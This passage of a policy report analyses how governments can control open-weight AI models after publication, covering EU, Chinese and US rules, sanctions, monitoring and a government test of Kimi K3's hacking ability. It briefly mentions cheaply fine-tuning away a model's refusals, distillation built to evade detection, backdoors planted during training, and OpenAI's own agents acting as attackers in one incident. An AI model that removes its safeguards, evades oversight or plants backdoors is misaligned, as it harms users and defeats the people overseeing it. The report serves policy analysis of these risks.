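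The Act applies to any developer, foreign or European, that makes a model available in the EU, which the Commission says includes uploading it to a public download site. It does not place a developer's duties on a person who downloads the weights for private use. A company that modifies a model can take on those duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, which is far more than it takes to fine-tune away a model's refusals.

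Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, and it can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall does little once weights are public, so the Act's requirements have to be effective before release. A developer that takes its duties seriously would have to consider what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, but no official has to agree with its conclusions before it publishes. This makes the Act much less intrusive than a licence but weaker, especially against a developer with no European business to lose.

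### China's draft export catalogue

China supplies nearly all of the leading open-weight models, so its rules on release could affect their spread more than any other country's. Reuters reported in the summer of 2026 that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other developers to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, according to Stanford China researcher Graham Webster in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all, according to the official text in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026).

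The draft would require a licence to export the core technologies of the most advanced models, including their weights, source code and architecture. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three thresholds: at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights), or a global top-ten ranking for certain capabilities at the time of export.

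Interpretations differ on how these thresholds combine. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, suggests that the size threshold applies only to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, says that meeting any one of the computing, size or ranking thresholds is enough, and treats important data as a separate ground for control. Akin reads the draft the same way, so this interpretation is more likely. Under it, K3 would need a licence because of its 2.8 trillion weights, even though it probably falls below the computing threshold.

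The thresholds for computing and size will cover more models each year as developers train larger ones. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. But both thresholds measure what went into a model rather than what it can do, and a given ability takes less computing power to reach every year. A developer with better methods could match K3's hacking skill with a model below both thresholds. The ranking threshold would still cover that model if it was among the best in the world, but only until ten others had overtaken it. In this respect the draft targets frontier models, and the commerce ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated.

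For open-weight models, the exemptions matter more than the thresholds. The controls would not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A model that its developer is about to publish is not yet in the public domain, so the ministry proposes automatic licences for open-source releases. Exporters could in most cases go ahead as soon as they file, according to the ministry's published answers in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

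The ministry says that under the draft, foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a developer's service without an export licence. Installing the same model on a server abroad would count as an export, although the licence could be automatic if the server belonged to the Chinese company's own cloud. The American directive of June, by contrast, treated foreign use of a hosted model as an export even though the weights stayed with Anthropic.

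The result is rather odd if the aim is to prevent misuse. A Chinese developer that wanted to share its weights with one foreign cloud company might have to wait for approval, while one that wanted to publish them for everyone could expect automatic approval. Yet the ministry says it is concerned partly that non-state actors could get dangerous AI technology, and publication is the easiest way for them to get it. The arrangement makes more sense as an attempt to keep the commercial benefits of open models while giving officials a chance to object. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts that approval will be as simple as it sounds. He thinks it is unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice, and that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect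 open-weight ecosystem*).

Another part of the draft comes closer to prevention by banning the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities would need a licence. According to Akin, the automatic licences are available only for technologies that need a licence, so a developer could not use one to publish banned technology.

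The ban could stop the release of the next model like K3 if officials apply it to any model capable of hacking, but it will have little effect on such general-purpose models if it covers only tools built for attack. Akin says the scope of the controls remains unsettled.

### What has happened to the Chinese draft

The public consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal, so the bans, licences and promised exemptions had apparently not taken effect.

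One part did take effect on 16 October and applies until the final catalogue replaces it. Anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the commerce ministry and state the recipient, country, intended use and approximate price. Jincheng Tongda & Neal include the licensing of model weights to foreign users among the exports that companies must register. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a newsletter's analysis of the draft, says no earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a requirement, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

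Registration has not stopped publication. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a claim from an account run by China's state broadcaster that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. The broadcaster has an interest in showing that the system runs smoothly, but Moonshot also published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November.

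Developers do seem to be changing what they publish. Writing about the ministry's meetings, Webster suggested watching for two signs of official pressure: closed releases from companies that used to publish their best models, and open-weight models with limits that the government had required. By mid-November, something resembling both had appeared. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Hy4 and K3.1 Pro before releasing them.

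Alibaba's decision is weak evidence that the draft caused these changes, because the company had already kept a flagship model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. The changes at Tencent and Moonshot are stronger evidence, since both came soon after the draft proposed a ban on exactly that kind of ability. But Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has said publicly that models will soon be good enough at hacking and biology to do real harm, so the company may have acted on its own judgement.

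Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so. That seems right. China is the only government that could now stop most frontier open-weight releases by refusing permission to its own companies, and it is building the office that would do this. Whether it refuses depends on whether it comes to see publication as a danger to itself.

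### The American rule on remote access to chips

The United States cannot refuse Moonshot permission to publish, but it has some influence over the chips Moonshot uses. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could get around this by renting the same chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this route, due to take effect four days later.

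The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country on a US list that includes China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, and it applies to a single data centre or to several that share computing resources or workloads. Access through an intermediary counts, and an owner that starts to rent out chips in this way after delivery also needs permission. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days from the effective date, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

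To avoid liability, a supplier has to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS treats that as a warning sign, which the supplier must resolve before going ahead. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt if suppliers report each month what they shipped, how much, when and to whom.

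BIS will consider licence applications under the rule case by case, and a company can apply for an exclusion if it uses the computing only for a commercial recommendation system, such as one that suggests products to shoppers. Many holders of open-weight models fall outside the rule, including an American host that serves K3 to American customers on any number of chips and a criminal who rents one server.

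### What the threshold allows

By this report's own arithmetic, the threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Total processing performance is speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the 16-bit operations common in training, the threshold is therefore 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10^17) operations a second. An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units.

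Training never uses chips at their full rated speed. If it achieves 40%, the data centre performs 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second, and the time for a training run of 10^26 operations is

10^26 / (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about 10.6 years.

No developer would wait that long, so the rule is an obstacle at this scale. But a training run of 10^26 operations is very large, and the estimate for K3 above suggests that a developer can build a leading open-weight model with far fewer. The table applies the same speed to smaller jobs, counting six operations per active weight per token. The amounts of training text are assumptions. The third row uses the size of Xing4.1-Preview, a model from state-owned China Telecom with 285 billion weights, of which 17 billion are active for each token.

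| Job | Operations | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 10.6 years |
| Training a model of K3's size on 30 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2 years |
| Training a model of Xing4.1-Preview's size on 30 trillion tokens | 3.1 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| Fine-tuning K3 on 1 billion tokens | 6.2 × 10^20 | 35 minutes |

Training with 8-bit operations, which the same chips perform twice as fast, would roughly halve these times. A less efficient cluster would take longer. Even with 8-bit training, a company below the threshold would need about a year to train one model of K3's size, not counting failed runs and experiments. The frontier would advance during that year, so the rule could make it harder for Chinese developers to keep up. It would do much less to stop them from training smaller models.

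Running a published model requires relatively few chips. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, close to what 2.8 trillion weights need at 4 bits each. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so three servers can hold one copy and leave some memory for processing requests. At 24 chips per copy, 760 chips could run about 31 copies, each answering many users at once. A company might also be able to rent 760 chips across several data centres that do not share workloads, because each copy can run on its own. Splitting one training run between the data centres would be far more difficult, and would bring them under the rule as linked data centres.

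A small group that wants one copy of K3 therefore needs only about 3% of the threshold. The rule delays new frontier models far more than it limits the use of published ones.

### Domestic chips, smuggling, retaliation and lost visibility

China's own chips are the most serious threat to that delay. China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026), and then published the weights. Each chip can perform about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to a commonly cited estimate. If that is right, the cluster has more than eight times the computing power that the American rule allows a data centre to provide without a licence. At 40% of its rated speed, it could train a model of K3's size on 30 trillion tokens in about three months, and complete a run of 10^26 operations in about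 15 months.

Supporters of the rule can reply that the model China Telecom actually trained has only about a tenth as many weights as K3. The published specifications are also not independent test results, as unwire.hk cautions. A large cluster of Huawei chips may run well below 40% of its rated speed, and one such cluster does not show that Huawei can make enough chips to meet Chinese developers' demand. If those developers had all the domestic chips they needed, they would have little reason to rent American ones abroad. But restrictions also give them a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, so the rule's effect will probably be greatest in its first years.

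Smuggling is another way round the rule, and closing the legal rental route makes it more attractive. A Chinese company could also rent through a foreign firm that hides its ownership. The American response is to use customer checks and the monthly reports from the five countries, which would help investigators notice a buyer whose orders make no sense for its business. These checks should work better against large training clusters, because hundreds of chips in one place need a building, a power supply and regular payments, but they are unlikely to catch someone who needs only 24 chips.

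Some critics of export controls fear that China will retaliate. On 30 November its commerce ministry announced export controls on advanced humanoid robots. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), another Bloomberg report, calls this a tit-for-tat move but links it to American restrictions on robots in July, not to the chip rule. The draft catalogue cannot be a response to the chip rule because it came out a month earlier. The ministry says it is not aimed at any country. There is no clear case of retaliation for the rule yet, but the rule had been in force for less than two weeks when China announced the robot controls.

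China might retaliate by withholding the weights of its best models, which would hurt the many foreign companies that build on them. An American official whose main worry is that terrorists will download those weights would welcome this retaliation, but one who wants American businesses to have cheap models, or who uses Chinese models to test defences, would see it as a loss.

The last objection is that the licensing rule could leave the United States knowing less about Chinese AI development. When a Chinese developer rents chips from a foreign data centre, the owner knows who the customer is and how much computing it uses, and American officials may be able to ask for that information. If the developer moves to Huawei chips at home, officials lose that source and may learn about a new model only when its weights appear online. BIS could preserve some of this information by approving enough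 applications to keep Chinese companies renting abroad and making reports on large training runs a condition of each licence. If it refuses nearly all applications, companies will have no reason to apply. The rule allows either approach, and by early December BIS had published too little about its decisions to show which it would take.

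## Sanctions on developers, hosts and users

After a developer has published a model, a government can still sanction the people who made it, host it or use it. A sanction is a penalty that a government imposes on someone for doing something it objects to. It can deprive the target of something it needs, or discourage others from doing what the target did. Either way, the government has to control something the target values. Sanctions would therefore do the most harm to targets such as a developer that wants foreign investors, and might not affect a criminal who has already downloaded a copy.

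### What each kind of sanction cuts off

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties that nobody may supply with American-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. Commerce added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on 23 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), suppliers need a licence to provide these companies with any item covered by American export rules, and officials will presume that they should refuse it. A committee drawn from several departments decides whom to list and does not have to prove an offence. It listed the seven for a "significant risk" of diverting advanced chips, without saying that any of them had done so.

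The list restricts what people send to a company, not what they get from it. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report, describes a listing as a way to block American access to a Chinese laboratory's technology. This is misleading for published weights, because someone who downloads a file exports nothing. Commerce listed Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but the company kept publishing models, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

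A listing can still hurt a developer that needs American chips or servers, though experts dispute how much. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that the November listings will do almost nothing to stop their main target, the cloud company Megaspeed, from buying Nvidia chips. Commerce left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to foreign-made goods that use American technology, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. If so, the listing still matters because officials will probably refuse Megaspeed a licence that it might otherwise have obtained.

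Asset blocking goes much further, freezing whatever the target owns in the United States and barring Americans from nearly all dealings with it. Foreign banks often drop a blocked customer too, because they need access to dollars. The Treasury runs most blocking programmes. In October 2026 the State Department imposed blocking sanctions on Shanghai Zhisuan, an AI company founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing Google's trade secrets. It also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a Chinese venture capital firm, and three of its funds. According to the department's fact sheet, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *US Blacklists Sam Altman’s Old Y Combinator China Pick* (2026), MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money after Ding boasted of his knowledge of Google's systems.

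This kind of sanction would worry Moonshot more than most. Singh reported in July, in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*, that Moonshot was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong and raising money at a valuation of about $50 billion. If it were sanctioned, many investors would leave rather than risk losing their own access to American banks. People running a free copy of K3 at home don't face this risk.

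A ban on hosting or using a named model works on the companies that distribute it. Large hosts have known addresses and other business to protect, so they would probably comply within days. Individual users are harder to reach, and governments have sometimes chosen not to try. When the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States in 2024, it said that people who kept using the software would face no penalty. It also stopped Kaspersky from sending updates. Antivirus software soon loses most of its value without updates, but K3 would keep working.

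Prosecution targets the person who misuses a model. Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whether or not the attacker used AI, so prosecutors do not need a ban on any model or proof of which one was used. The threat of prosecution matters to employees, hobbyists and criminals in countries that cooperate with the investigation. It matters much less to a ransomware crew in Russia, whose constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, and it may not matter at all to a terrorist who expects to die.

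Prosecution is also slow. Ding downloaded the stolen files shortly before he left Google in December 2023. According to UA.News' *The U.S. has imposed sanctions on a Chinese company*, a court convicted him in January 2026 and sentenced him to a year in prison in September, and the sanctions on his company came a month later. The sanctions therefore came almost three years after the download, in a field where Moonshot has been publishing a major model every six months.

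### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched K3, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably for training (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). He also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable. According to Singh, he described an internal system that could distil American models on a large scale while making this hard to detect.

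Researchers quickly questioned the timing, because Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July, only 15 days before Moonshot launched K3. 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026), a Chinese-language report, quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who said that distillation alone could not produce a model like K3 in that time. It also quotes Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, who said two weeks was too short to collect the data, train the model and release it.

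The objection is convincing against the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly by copying Fable, but weaker against the claim that it made some use of Fable's answers. Fable had also been available before Anthropic switched it off on 12 June, and a developer can add another model's answers in the last, much shorter stages of training. Moonshot says K3's gains came from its own changes to the architecture. A person familiar with the company later told Reuters that Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences against distillation had slowed its work, and that it had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. If true, this suggests that Moonshot uses distillation, but it does not show how much Fable contributed to K3.

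The chip accusation does not depend on those dates. If Moonshot acquired GB300 servers, someone probably broke American export rules. It is less clear that using chips in Thailand is an offence, because BIS moved to stop remote chip rental only in November. Singh reported that BIS was already investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips through unofficial channels. Kratsios made his accusations in a post on X, and there is still little public evidence for them.

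Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had found traces of American models' watermarks in Chinese ones, and that companies found to have stolen American technology could face sanctions or be placed on the Entity List. Officials had apparently been considering broader measures. According to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*, which cites Politico, senior officials discussed Chinese open-weight models on 20 July but did not seriously consider banning them outright. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban particular models on national security grounds.

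A sanction for distillation would punish a developer for how it made its model. It would apply to a company that distilled Fable and kept the result private, but not to one that published an equally dangerous model trained without distillation. Such a sanction could slow the spread of dangerous abilities by making it harder to catch up cheaply, but only as a side effect. Banning a named model for its hacking ability would address the danger more directly.

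### The July letters and the interests behind them

American companies had organised against a ban before the government proposed one. On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios on behalf of nearly 200 startups and other organisations. It argued that American leadership requires both good American open-weight models and access to those already available worldwide. It asked for targeted safeguards, saying that a ban on downloads would not stop Chinese models from spreading in other markets and would leave American startups less able to compete.

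One member, Suhail Doshi, told Politico that a ban would cause "hundreds of companies to shut down immediately". He gave no figures, and the claim is probably an exaggeration. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* lists several American open-weight models that such companies might switch to, including Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. Switching would take work, and these models might not be good or cheap enough for some products. Doshi also said the ban would be great for Anthropic, because startups would have to pay for its closed models.

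Two days later, a group of much larger companies published a letter of their own, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first 32 companies and organisations to sign included Nvidia, Meta and IBM, and Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposes prohibition. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to their attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

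Hugging Face said it had turned to a Chinese model during the July attack because closed models restricted cybersecurity work, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). A ban on using Chinese models would have taken that tool from Hugging Face and made no difference to the attackers, which were OpenAI's own agents. This is a strong example for supporters of open weights, but a single incident cannot show whether defenders gain more from open weights overall, and a developer of closed models could meet the same need by giving verified defenders more access.

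Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft sells access to open-weight models through its cloud. The Decoder notes that many also want to limit the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other side, those two companies compete with cheaper Chinese models, and the New York Times reported that both were privately lobbying to restrict those models.

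OpenAI nevertheless signed the 24 July letter. The letter defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique but accepts "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful uses of it, so a company can sign it and still want the government to punish Moonshot.

Supporters of restrictions also give reasons other than protecting company profits. If a company can copy an expensive model cheaply and give the result away, its rivals have less reason to pay to develop the next one. According to NDTV, American officials who favour a tougher line fear that Beijing is using cheap models to make American companies dependent on Chinese AI. Others worry that a developer could build backdoors into a model during training. An engineer quoted by Singh agreed that this is technically possible, but said that many large companies reduce the risk by running models on isolated servers. Isolation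 helps stop a model from sending data out, but offers less protection if the model writes subtly unsafe code.

*Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) quotes experts who say that a ban would expose American weakness and would not stop China's progress. The conclusion is predictable, since the article appeared in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. But the startups' letter agrees with it on one practical point, that models would keep spreading outside the United States.

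### What the government had done by late November

By late November 2026 the United States had not put Moonshot on the Entity List, blocked its assets, banned K3 or made American hosts liable for offering it. Moonshot was not among the seven companies listed on 23 November. Reuters reported on 18 November, in the article carried by NDTV, that officials had stopped short of punitive action against Chinese AI companies. Z.ai is an exception, but it was added to the Entity List in January 2025 for reasons unrelated to distillation.

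The nearest thing to a sanction on an open-weight developer that month was the listing of one of those seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Apex was listed because of the risk of chip diversion, which Alibaba denies, and Alibaba has promised to use every legal means to fight the decision. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that in late October a federal judge had already blocked some of the restrictions that came with Alibaba's place on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military links.

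The delay is partly due to fear of China's response. In June, Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List the year before, but that the administration had held back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. Commerce had published no additions since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to the same report, carried by Republic World as *US Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms*.

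The fear is reasonable. On 22 June China's commerce ministry banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies and said it was responding to the Pentagon's longer list, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The United States relies on two of the ten, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths.

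Officials have looked for weaker measures instead. One plan would require American companies to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that Qwen runs its customer service agent. The plan relies on embarrassment, which may work on a well-known brand but not on a small company that few people have heard of. Reuters found in September that a federal website was also using a Chinese model, made by Alibaba, to help people search proposed regulations.

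Congress has concentrated on government purchases. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes H.R. 10670, a House bill introduced on 1 October that would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department and names Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. Neither bill had become law by mid-October. Both would affect government contractors, but a company with only private customers could ignore them.

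Moonshot suffered setbacks in 2026, though not from a designation. Anthropic says its new defences cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, another Reuters report, says these defences have slowed Moonshot, and that the company expects the gap between major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026). These estimates come from anonymous sources. If they are right, measures that denied Moonshot what it needs to train new models set it back more than four months of threatened sanctions did.

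### Copies, derivatives and foreign hosts

A sanction on Moonshot limits what Moonshot can buy, sell and own. A copy of K3 on a law firm's server runs on hardware that the firm controls, and would keep running even if Moonshot went bankrupt. The firm would lose future versions and support, which matters if it wants to keep up with the frontier, but a criminal who only needs K3's existing hacking ability would lose nothing.

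Large American hosts are more exposed, partly because K3's licence requires them to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, these hosts generally could not sign it or pay for it. They would have to drop K3, get permission from the Treasury or run the model in breach of its licence. An Entity List designation would not have this effect, because paying a licence fee is not an export.

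Derivatives are harder to deal with. Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Anysphere, started as a version of Kimi. Asset blocking might stop Anysphere from paying Moonshot but would not by itself make Composer 2 Moonshot's property, and if a ban named only Kimi, officials would have to decide whether it covered Composer 2. Section 1651 is meant to settle this. It would cover models whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantization (storing weights with fewer bits). That would clearly include qtum's compressed K3, and probably Composer 2.

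The word "substantially" would be hard to apply in borderline cases. If an American company trained its own model on a trillion tokens, 1% of which came from K3, the model's weights would look nothing like K3's, and an inspector might find no trace of where the 1% came from. Such a rule would have to rely on suppliers to declare what they used. Government contractors have a good reason to be honest, since they can lose contracts and be prosecuted for a false declaration, but a small developer who uploads a model under another name has much less reason.

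An American hosting ban would not bind a European host that had no American owners, staff or servers. American customers could keep sending it requests unless the ban also covered use. Washington could still pressure the host by threatening its supply of American chips. If Moonshot were blocked, Washington might also sanction a host that paid Moonshot, treating the payments as material support. A European host that depends on Nvidia chips and dollar payments would probably comply, but one that served local customers on hardware it already owned might not. Either way, the model files would remain available from Chinese download sites.

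### Whether sanctions law can cover published weights

Most American asset-blocking programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The president may not use the act to regulate trade, directly or indirectly, in "information or informational materials" of any format, an exemption that Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994. The statute's examples include books, films, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

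Published weights have a fair claim to this exemption. They are a finished file of numbers, available to everyone, and the statute does not require that people be able to read the material without a machine. The argument against exempting them is that people value weights for what they do when run, which makes them seem more like a tool than a book. Treasury also interprets the exemption narrowly. Its Iran rules, for example, exclude material that did not exist when the parties made their deal, as well as substantive alterations to existing material. By that standard, simply downloading K3 might be exempt, but Together AI's partnership covering Moonshot's future models would not be. No court appears to have ruled on whether the exemption covers weights.

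In 2020 two federal judges applied the limit to a software service, blocking the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok partly because the videos its users shared were informational materials. The Treasury met a different limit after it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that hides where money came from, in 2022. In 2024 an appeals court held that the Treasury could not block the parts of the service that ran automatically and that nobody could alter, because they were not anyone's property. Downloaded weights are similarly beyond their maker's control, but Moonshot still claims rights over K3 through its licence, so the comparison is imperfect.

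The exemption makes a quick ban by presidential order legally risky, but Congress can avoid it by passing a separate law, as it did with TikTok in 2024. That law penalised app stores and hosting companies, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, mainly because China might obtain data on about 170 million American users. That reasoning would not work well for K3, because a business that runs the model on its own server sends Moonshot no data. A law against hosting K3 would need another justification, such as evidence of a backdoor or of serious hacking ability.

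### What sanctions did to spyware companies

Commercial spyware is the best test case for sanctions on scattered private sellers of a hacking tool. NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, which can take over a phone without its owner noticing. The US Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List in November 2021, after governments used Pegasus against journalists, activists and officials.

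The listing hurt NSO, which had about $500 million of debt, and the rating agency Moody's soon warned that the company might default. The American defence contractor L3Harris considered buying NSO's technology but gave up in 2022 after the White House objected. That summer NSO cut about 100 jobs and its chief executive stepped down. But the company survived, and in October 2025 it confirmed that American investors had bought control of it.

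Intellexa, which sold a similar product called Predator through a changing group of companies in several European countries, was a harder target. The Treasury sanctioned its founder, Tal Dilian, an associate and five of the companies in March 2024, and added more names that September. Recorded Future, a security company that tracks Predator's servers, saw activity fall after the first sanctions and public exposure. By September 2024 it had found new servers and signs of customers in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in June 2025 it reported a customer in Mozambique. Google wrote in December 2025 that Intellexa was still among the most active users of previously unknown software flaws. Later that month the Treasury removed three people connected to Intellexa from its sanctions list.

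Atlantic Council researchers who mapped the wider spyware market found that sellers often change their names, owners and countries. A listed company's business can therefore easily continue under an unlisted name. It is also hard to attribute the decline in Predator's activity to sanctions alone, because researchers were publishing details of its servers at about the same time, which forced its operators to rebuild them.

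The two cases suggest that sanctions do the most damage to companies that want Western money and a good reputation. Moonshot plans to sell shares, so in this respect it resembles NSO more than Intellexa. Hosts such as Fireworks and Together AI have even more to lose from sanctions.

The spyware precedent probably overstates how much sanctions would affect people who already hold the weights. Apple and Google keep repairing the flaws that spyware exploits, so customers rely on the seller to keep supplying new ones. Sanctions that disrupt the seller can therefore make customers' existing copies less effective. K3 does not depend on Moonshot in this way, and its holders can use it to look for new flaws themselves.

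## Monitoring: what can be seen after publication

A government has to know what is happening before it can sanction a host, warn a hospital or prosecute an attacker. Nobody can see every request to a published model, as the developer of a closed model can, but people can still monitor four things.

| What people monitor | Who can observe it | What stays hidden | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
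| What the model can do | Anyone with the weights and enough hardware | What a holder adds by fine-tuning | How urgently to patch, and whether to publish the next model |
| Where copies and derivatives go | Download sites, and anyone who inspects a published derivative | Private transfers, and derivatives offered only as a service | Whom to warn about a flaw, and what an agency may buy |
| Who runs it at scale | Hosts and cloud companies | Use on a holder's own hardware | Whether to question, refuse or cut off a customer |
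| What harm follows | Victims and investigators | Unnoticed attacks, and often which model the attacker used | Where to spend on defence, and whether to tighten the rules |

The largest gap in monitoring is models run on private hardware. If someone copies the files and runs the model offline, nobody else can log their requests. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, beyond the reach of cloud monitoring. For now, most K3 users can still be monitored because of the model's size. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more AI chips for serving K3 and describes it as open but not runnable by most people who hold it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

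### The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested K3's hacking ability. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights.

The first test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn a known vulnerability into a working attack and gets credit for each stage it reaches: running the faulty code, crashing the program, reading and writing memory at will, controlling what the program does next, and executing any code the attacker chooses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* gives scores of 32.2% for K3, 24.4%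 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 never reached the last stage, which the American models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had already used on GLM-5.2. The network had about 20 machines in four sections, and each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

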